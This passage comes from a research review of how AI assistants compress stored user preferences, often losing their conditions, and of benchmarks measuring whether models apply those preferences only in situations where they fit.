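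The explanation is less well supported than the result. The labelled version differs from the bracketed one in several ways, so Kwon tested other versions that changed fewer things at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each change added or removed.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels to details on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Take the details out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
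| Turn the unbracketed details into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both Haiku and Sonnet, but full sentences helped only Haiku. The irrelevant sentence helped neither model. It appeared to harm Sonnet, but a second scoring method reversed that result. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim that one mechanism explains the effect, and advises developers to make the qualification explicit and to test formats on their own model. Plain sentences stating the source and certainty came within about three points of labelled fields on both models, but the experiment was too small to show that the two formats are equally good.

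Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost the qualification about 70% of the time and Sonnet about 44%. However, the word limits were extreme, at roughly three words or fewer per note. With looser limits, the formats differed little.

At the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of the bracketed claims into plain facts and dropped 52% entirely. With labelled fields, it turned only 11% into plain facts and dropped 45%. For the investor, a missing note is probably better than an unconditional one, because an assistant that reads "wants bonds" has no apparent reason to ask about her preference, whereas one with no record of it does.

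The experiment tested doubts and sources, so its 15-point gain may not apply to conditions. A model may be less likely to remove a condition, because a condition changes what the assistant should do. Thorne's threshold still disappeared, though under different instructions. To test conditions directly, researchers could write two versions of the investor's preference, one with "(once 18,000 saved)" in brackets and one with a field labelled "applies when". They could then compress both and ask the model what she wants with 17,000 saved and with 18,000 saved.

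Labelled fields helped least when sources disagreed, with a gain of about 12 points on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet, though only seven claims were of this kind. In one of them, a sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship while the account plan listed Berlin, and a single field had to hold both sources. A single "applies when" field could have the same problem with a client who wants shares only if his reserve is full and his job is permanent, unless he is about to buy a house. The format would need to record several conditions and how they combine.

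### Choosing a remedy

Keeping the user's own words has the most direct evidence, because Garg and colleagues tested it on conditions. It avoids summary errors, but the entries are longer and harder to retrieve. A developer could reduce both problems by storing a short entry for searching along with the user's exact sentences. The investor's entry might be "shares or bonds, depends on savings", and whenever the software retrieved it, the model would also receive her original instruction of about 35 words. That instruction includes the return she would give up for safety, which a summary could easily omit.

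This works less well when a user reveals a condition over several conversations. The exact sentence "shares make me nervous at the moment" is of little help without the earlier message about her reserve. The system would have to link the two, and a graph could help with that. StructMem's results on conditional questions are encouraging, but it differs from the other systems in more than its use of a graph, so its results don't show that the graph preserved the conditions. Garg and colleagues suggest combining formats, with conditional rules in a graph and other personal facts in an ordinary list.

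There is good evidence that separate fields preserve doubt, but Kwon's experiments don't show whether they preserve conditions. Their practical advantage is that a program can easily check whether the "applies when" field is empty and, if so, prompt the assistant to ask the user. The program can't tell whether the field is right, so a model that wrote "always" for the investor would pass the check. A rule format also doesn't guarantee that the model fills in the condition. CLIPR recorded "after lunch" for one drinks rule but dropped "with a meal" from another.

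Checking a model's notes after it writes them is a useful extra safeguard, but the check has to cover the final version. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon asked a model to restore any doubts it had dropped. The model repaired eight notes, but this changed none of the final results, because it usually added the doubts in brackets and the next round of compression removed them. An assistant that regularly summarises its old summaries could lose a restored condition in the same way.

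A developer could also train the model that writes the summaries, rewarding notes that lead to good decisions later. Whether the notes kept their conditions would depend on the decisions used for training. If every example came from a period when the investor was still building her reserve, "prefers bonds" would earn the same reward as her full instruction and use fewer words. The training would also need examples in which her reserve is full, where the shorter note would lead to a wrong recommendation.

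## Tests of whether models apply a stored preference only where it fits

An assistant that has kept the investor's full instruction still has to judge whether the instruction applies to her bonus. Tests of that judgment give the model the complete preference, so a wrong answer can't be the result of details lost earlier when the preference was summarized or stored.

### Personal style in formal messages

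*BenchPreS* (March 2026) uses preferences about how the assistant writes. The researchers invented ten users, each with about 152 stored entries. Five of those are preferences, which cover a role for the assistant, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. The model writes a message for each user in 39 formal contexts, such as asking a bank loan officer for a personal loan. This makes 10 × 39 × 5 = 1,950 cases in which a preference either suits the message or doesn't. For example, bold text suits a message to a tax official, but a humorous tone does not. Three of the researchers labelled the preferences independently and dropped any on which they disagreed.

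A second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which preferences showed up in each message. The researchers then calculated two rates:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

The two rates are informative only together, because a model that applied every preference would score 100% on both, and one that never used its memory would score 0% on both. A selective model would have a low first rate and a high second one.

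Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the unsuitable preferences and 88.69% of the suitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap of the ten models, applying 40.95% of the unsuitable preferences and 87.33% of the suitable ones. Failures included a rental history told from a comedian's perspective, a legal dispute formatted as a school newsletter, and a message to an insurance agent signed "Rambo". The unsuitable preferences also made some messages less effective. A model that rated how well each message achieved its purpose gave Gemini 3 Pro an average of 4.9 out of 5 without preferences in memory and 3.7 with them, while GPT-5.2's rating barely changed.

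Poor recall doesn't explain these errors. When the researchers asked the ten models to list each user's preferences, every model named all of them. Turning on explicit reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, didn't make the models more selective either. It raised both rates in the two model families the researchers compared. In one failed case, the model's reasoning listed the newsletter format, the sarcastic tone and the nickname as requirements, and the model checked off each one.

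### Whether models treat preferences as rules

The researchers conclude that current models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules". Gemini 3 Pro fits that description because it applied suitable and unsuitable preferences at nearly equal rates, but GPT-5.2 applied suitable preferences more than twice as often as unsuitable ones. The researchers also report that models which apply more suitable preferences misapply more unsuitable ones. That pattern disappears without the two models that applied the fewest suitable preferences. Six of the ten models applied between 86% and 89% of suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%, so a model can evidently misapply fewer preferences without applying fewer suitable ones.

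Their own prompt test is stronger evidence against the claim. They added two sentences to the instructions, telling the model to include only preferences that suit the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms. The table shows both rates, in percent, before and after this change.

| Model | Misapplied, default | Misapplied, new prompt | Rightly applied, default | Rightly applied, new prompt |
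|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48 | 12.80 | 88.69 | 84.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15 | 40.68 | 87.63 | 84.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99 | 14.04 | 87.93 | 84.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95 | 21.52 | 87.33 | 86.55 |

The average message had 3.3 unsuitable preferences and 1.7 suitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro therefore went from including about 2.9 unsuitable preferences per message to about 0.4, while its rate of correct application fell by 3.82 percentage points. It must already have been able to tell most suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Its default behaviour more likely came from following its instructions, which said that stored knowledge "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The researchers took that wording from the template OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in September 2025.

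Reasoning also became useful under the new prompt. The version of Qwen3 235B with reasoning misapplied fewer preferences and correctly applied more than the version without it. Reasoning may simply make a model more thorough at whatever its instructions emphasise.

Two extra sentences probably won't solve the problem for a real assistant, though. They hint that some preferences don't belong, which is true of about two in three in this test, yet DeepSeek V3.2 still misapplied 41%. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with a human on 88.67% of 300 sampled cases, so its mistakes could make up a fair part of a rate as low as 12.80%.

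### Scoring two situations together

*PairPref*, from September 2026, tests preferences about what to recommend, which is closer to the investor's case. It has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences in areas such as food, films and daily routines. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request.

In one pair of situations, a user who needs food "genuinely hot" asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first, he is eating alone, and in the second, he is sharing his bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. He likes hot food in both, but the preference should decide the order only in the first.

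The researchers count a pair as correct only when both answers are right. A model that always recommends the hottest dish, or never does, then gets 0% instead of the 50% it would get if they scored the answers separately. Scoring pairs also shows whether a model's correct answers fall in the same pairs, because a model that is right 75% of the time in each kind of situation could get anywhere from 50% to 75% of the pairs right.

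The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the selection test, the model chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, two depart from it (one explicitly), and one answers an unrelated question. In the writing test, the model writes its own reply. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Chose the preference where it fits | Chose it where it doesn't | Both choices right | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
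|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

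Seven of the eight models chose the right reply in both situations for more than half of the pairs, but none wrote two suitable answers for even a fifth of them. Claude Opus 5 chose best but used the preference in both written answers for 88.7% of pairs. Even on pairs where a model had made both choices correctly, it used the preference in both written answers for 71.8% to 92.2% of them, depending on the model.

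When the researchers removed the stored preferences, five models still picked the preference-following reply in 30–40% of the situations where it fitted and only 2–3% of those where it didn't. That gap is more than half the size of the one with the preferences present. Much of the models' apparent skill at choosing may therefore come from matching a reply to the situation, without weighing any preference. A model writing its own answer has no ready-made alternative to compare.

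Models can also judge fairly well whether a preference applies when asked directly. The researchers had a model make only this judgment, without writing a recommendation. It said yes in 87.9% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't. This suggests that an assistant could first decide whether a preference applies and only then write its answer, which the researchers propose testing.

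They did test a stricter prompt that tells the model a preference can be true of the user without applying to the request. When choosing, Claude Opus 5 misused the preference less often (3.6% instead of 11.5%), but it also used it less where it fitted (67.6% instead of 76.4%). Results for written answers are available for five models:

| Model | Used it in both answers, default | Used it in both, stricter prompt | Both answers right, default | Both right, stricter prompt |
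|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | 54.0 | 17.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1 | 72.5 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3 | 84.6 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

This effect is much weaker than the prompt's effect in *BenchPreS*. The default instructions here already told models to use memories only when relevant, so there was less to gain from repeating it. The tasks are also harder. In *BenchPreS*, a model can simply leave a joke out of a letter, but here a model that sets aside a preference for spicy food has to suggest a different dish. It also has to infer from a companion's hiccups that a milder dish would be better, which is less obvious than that a court clerk doesn't want emojis.

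### When following the preference may be right

One published failure shows how much the wording of a preference matters. According to the stored entry, the user "only drinks hand-poured single-origin" coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee. He asks what to order at a market counter, once with enough credit on his wristband for anything and once with only enough for the self-serve urn.

Claude Opus 5 picked the correct reply from the four in both situations, the pour-over in the first and the house drip coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to "Skip the urn", spend the credit on food, and walk to a café that pours coffee by hand. The judge marked this as a failure because the answer used the preference and didn't fit the situation.

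The user might disagree with the judge. Someone who only drinks hand-poured coffee may prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn, and he never said that a low balance changes this. If the entry had recorded an allergy, refusing the urn would clearly have been right. The label assumes that his preference is weaker than its wording, so a model must relax his stated limit to pass. The entry about hot food is also strongly worded: it says that anything less than mouth-numbing isn't worth ordering. But the model has a better reason to depart from that entry, because another person has to eat from the same bowl.

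Researchers could measure how much the wording matters by running the same pairs with three versions of each entry, such as "only drinks hand-poured coffee", "prefers hand-poured coffee" and "prefers hand-poured coffee when he can afford it". If models recommended the urn far more often with the second and third versions, many of the current failures would come from taking an absolute rule literally. If they still didn't recommend the urn, they would be treating a mild or conditional preference as a rule.

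People mostly agree with the labels. Two annotators independently judged 200 pairs, after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. In 180 pairs, both annotators supported the original labels for both situations. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable, accepting the same set in only 62% of situations. In 35 pairs, at least one annotator did not reject the preference-following reply in the situation where it was supposed to be wrong. Reasonable people may therefore accept some of the answers that count as misuse.

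No person checked the written answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also helped to screen the pairs, scored them. Some indirect evidence suggests that it detects preferences sensibly. When the researchers removed the stored preferences, its average score for preference use in situations that didn't call for it fell from 65–84 out of 100 to 8–16, across six models. This drop supports its judgments about whether an answer used a preference, but not its separate judgments about whether an answer suited the situation.

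The researchers also excluded any pair in which an answer offered both options without committing to one, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if he has company. Together with invalid outputs, this removed 6% to 18% of each model's pairs. The exclusion makes sense here because the user had already described the situation. It would be a mistake in a test where the investor's assistant didn't know her balance, because "shares if your reserve is full, otherwise bonds" would then be a good answer. The exclusions don't change the overall result much, since no model's success rate would have exceeded about 29% even if every excluded pair had counted as a success.

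A more important limit for conditional preferences is that the users in these tests never state the conditions. *BenchPreS* takes them from the norms of formal writing, and *PairPref* takes them from circumstances such as a companion or a budget. The investor stated her condition, "once I have six months of expenses saved", which gives a model an explicit rule and a number to check. Applying that rule could be considerably easier than inferring an unstated exception, so these low scores don't show that a model would ignore her savings threshold.

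### Preferences that users reveal through feedback

In other tests, the condition comes from the user's own past behaviour. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants help writing her papers. With Dr. Chen, she wants to focus on classical methods, because she and Dr. Chen have disagreed before. With Dr. Park, who favours computational methods, she wants to embrace those methods in the text. She never states this as a rule, but she names the colleague in each request, and her complaints about the drafts gradually reveal what she wants.

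The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. The tested model reads these conversations and a new request, then predicts what the user will want this time. Another model breaks the prediction and the true preference into separate details and compares them. This comparison gives each prediction a precision and a recall score, with half credit for partial matches.

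Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. All ten are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the earlier conversations that shared the new request's context, Claude's precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant conversations. In a sample of 50 poor predictions by DeepSeek-R1, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

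Following a known preference was much easier. When the researchers told the models exactly what the user wanted, nine of the ten wrote responses that scored between 8.7 and 9.7 out of 10. These scores are compatible with the poor written answers in *PairPref*, because the difficult half of each pair in that test requires the model to set a preference aside, while the models here had to follow one that applied.

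In a third of the histories, the user had changed their mind about the same context. Most models did best on these histories, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Performance was generally higher when the relevant conversations came last, so the models probably give more weight to recent conversations, which would help because a changed preference is usually recent. This would look like good judgment when the investor fills her reserve and starts asking for shares. But if a broken boiler then drained the reserve, her most recent conversations would still be about shares, and a model could keep suggesting them even if she wanted them only while the reserve was intact.

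Each history tests only one new request, so the scores don't show whether a model would switch correctly between Dr. Chen and Dr. Park.

### Degrees of use

A preference can also be relevant without deciding the whole answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels for how much influence a preference should have: "ignore" if it should play no part, "support" if the answer should include suggestions based on it alongside general ones, and "dominate" if it should shape the whole answer. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help him sleep, the right label is "ignore".

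Their test set has 953 combinations of a preference and a request, all checked by people. The table shows how often people and four models picked the right label, in percent.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models did worst where they should have ignored the preference, although they were instructed to judge whether it applied. With several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, so these four models don't establish a trend.

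A reminder to check whether preferences apply did not help in their tests of written answers either. On cases that a commercial assistant had previously got wrong, responses handled every preference correctly 48% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 13% with the reminder. Together with the other two prompt tests, this suggests that a general instruction to be selective has unpredictable effects, so developers need to test it on the intended task.

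The researchers' own method, RP-Reasoner, gives the model a procedure to follow. It first lists several things that the user might mean, each using the preference to a different degree. For each one, the model imagines how the user would have phrased the request and compares this with the actual words. Someone who wanted a strong beat at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so "audio to help me sleep" counts against that reading. The model also ranks the readings by how plausible they are given what it knows about the user. The method adds the two ranks and picks the reading with the lowest total. This follows the form of Bayes' rule:

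P(meaning | request, memory) ∝ P(request | meaning, memory) × P(meaning | memory)

Ranks are a rough substitute for probabilities, because they don't show how much better one reading is than another. If the two rankings of three readings are exact opposites, each reading's ranks add up to 4 and the method picks at random. Even so, the method raised the share of commercial cases with every preference handled correctly from 48% to 73%. On the researchers' own test with several preferences, the share rose from 1.3% to 24.0%.

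This method relies on clues in the request, so it would do little for the investor's savings threshold. "Where should I invest my bonus?" contains no clue about whether she has 11,000 or 18,000 in savings. The "support" label is more useful for her trade-off, because her wish for safety should influence the choice of fund without settling it. But the label doesn't show how much weight to give that wish. An assistant could correctly label her preference "support" and still recommend a fund that costs her two and a half points of return for a benefit she values at one point.

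### OpenAI's guidance on overriding instructions

The April 2025 version of *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, distinguishes between two kinds of default instruction. Some defaults apply unless a user or developer explicitly overrides them. Others, called guidelines, can give way to contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing.

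The distinction applies to OpenAI's own defaults, but it would also suit stored preferences. If a model treated "likes jokes" as a guideline, it would leave jokes out of a letter to a court clerk without being asked. A peanut allergy would belong in the other group, and the model would set it aside only if the user explicitly said so. The investor's note, "prefers low risk", could also be a guideline, so a full reserve would be enough to override it.

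However, the guidance lists a user's history among the things that can override a default. If a model writes formally to officials by default, a stored taste for jokes could count as a reason to be less formal. The passage doesn't rank contextual cues, such as the recipient, above or below user history, such as the taste for jokes.

OpenAI's models let the situation override a preference more often than most models do. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate in formal messages was 40.95%, lower than that of any other model except the much smaller Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences at all. GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers 71.0% of the time, less often than the other seven models in its test. Both models therefore still often kept a preference that the researchers thought the situation should override. The comparison can't show whether the guidance had any effect, because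 the companies' models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how an AI system treats them so that they can question it. An assistant could make that easier by saying when it uses or sets aside a stored preference. It might tell the investor, "You wanted bonds until you had 18,000 saved. You have that now, so I'm suggesting shares." She could then correct the threshold, the balance or the conclusion. *PairPref*'s selection test gives the same credit whether a reply departs from the preference openly or silently, so the scores don't reward a model for giving the user a chance to make such corrections.
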